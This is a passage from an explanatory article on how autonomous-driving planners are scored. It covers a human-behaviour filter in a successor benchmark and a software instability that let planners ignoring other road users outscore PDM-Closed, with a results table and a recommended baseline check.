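Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". They leave a more precise version to future work. Removing the filter would create a different problem. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* that strict scoring can give zero to both the recorded human and PDM-Closed in highly interactive scenes.

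Wei and colleagues also found a case in which the filter reversed the ranking. They built two planners that ignore all other road users: one drives straight ahead, and the other follows the planned route on a map. They scored both with the successor's rules, using only the first stage and the 12,146 scenes of the original test.

With one combination of software versions, an unstable calculation of the car's speed sent both the simulated cars and the recorded human's path kilometers off the road. The human therefore counted as having left the road in almost every scene, so the filter did not penalize any planner that also left it.

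| | Unstable software | Unstable software, no filter | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 74.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 0.1 | 86.2 |
| Follows the route, ignores others | 79.2 | – | 45.1 |
| Drives straight, ignores others | 79.6 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

The instability caused the failure, but without the filter every score would have been close to zero and the error would have been obvious. The filter treats a fault that affects both the human and the planner the same way as a justified exception. With a different set of software versions, the human scored 98.8 and the straight-driving planner 12.5 on the 450 first-stage scenes of the official test. In those scenes the human broke none of the rules about staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane, so forgiveness of such violations doesn't explain the human's high score.

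Wei and colleagues limit their conclusion to this software setup and don't know how many published results it affected. Cao and colleagues had already warned that using a newer version of a numerical library or switching off the filter can change the scores, and asked researchers to use the official leaderboard. Wei and colleagues recommend running a planner that ignores other road users whenever someone reports such scores. If this planner beats the human, the evaluator should look for a fault in the scoring before comparing other planners.

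### What path distance is still good for

Open-loop tests remain in use because they take few resources and are repeatable. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists path distance among the typical measures, but recommends using open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators, because they can't measure how a planner's errors accumulate or whether it recovers. It also describes a driving dataset from the driverless taxi company Waymo, whose measures include a score based on human ratings. Raters can give credit for a good path that the recorded driver didn't take, but using their ratings again raises the question of whose preferences count, as in the Minecraft competition.

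The original benchmark's designers recommend using it alongside full simulators, where the planner's decisions affect what happens next. Cao and colleagues validated their successor benchmark against such a simulator, but don't claim that its scores predict a car's performance on real roads.
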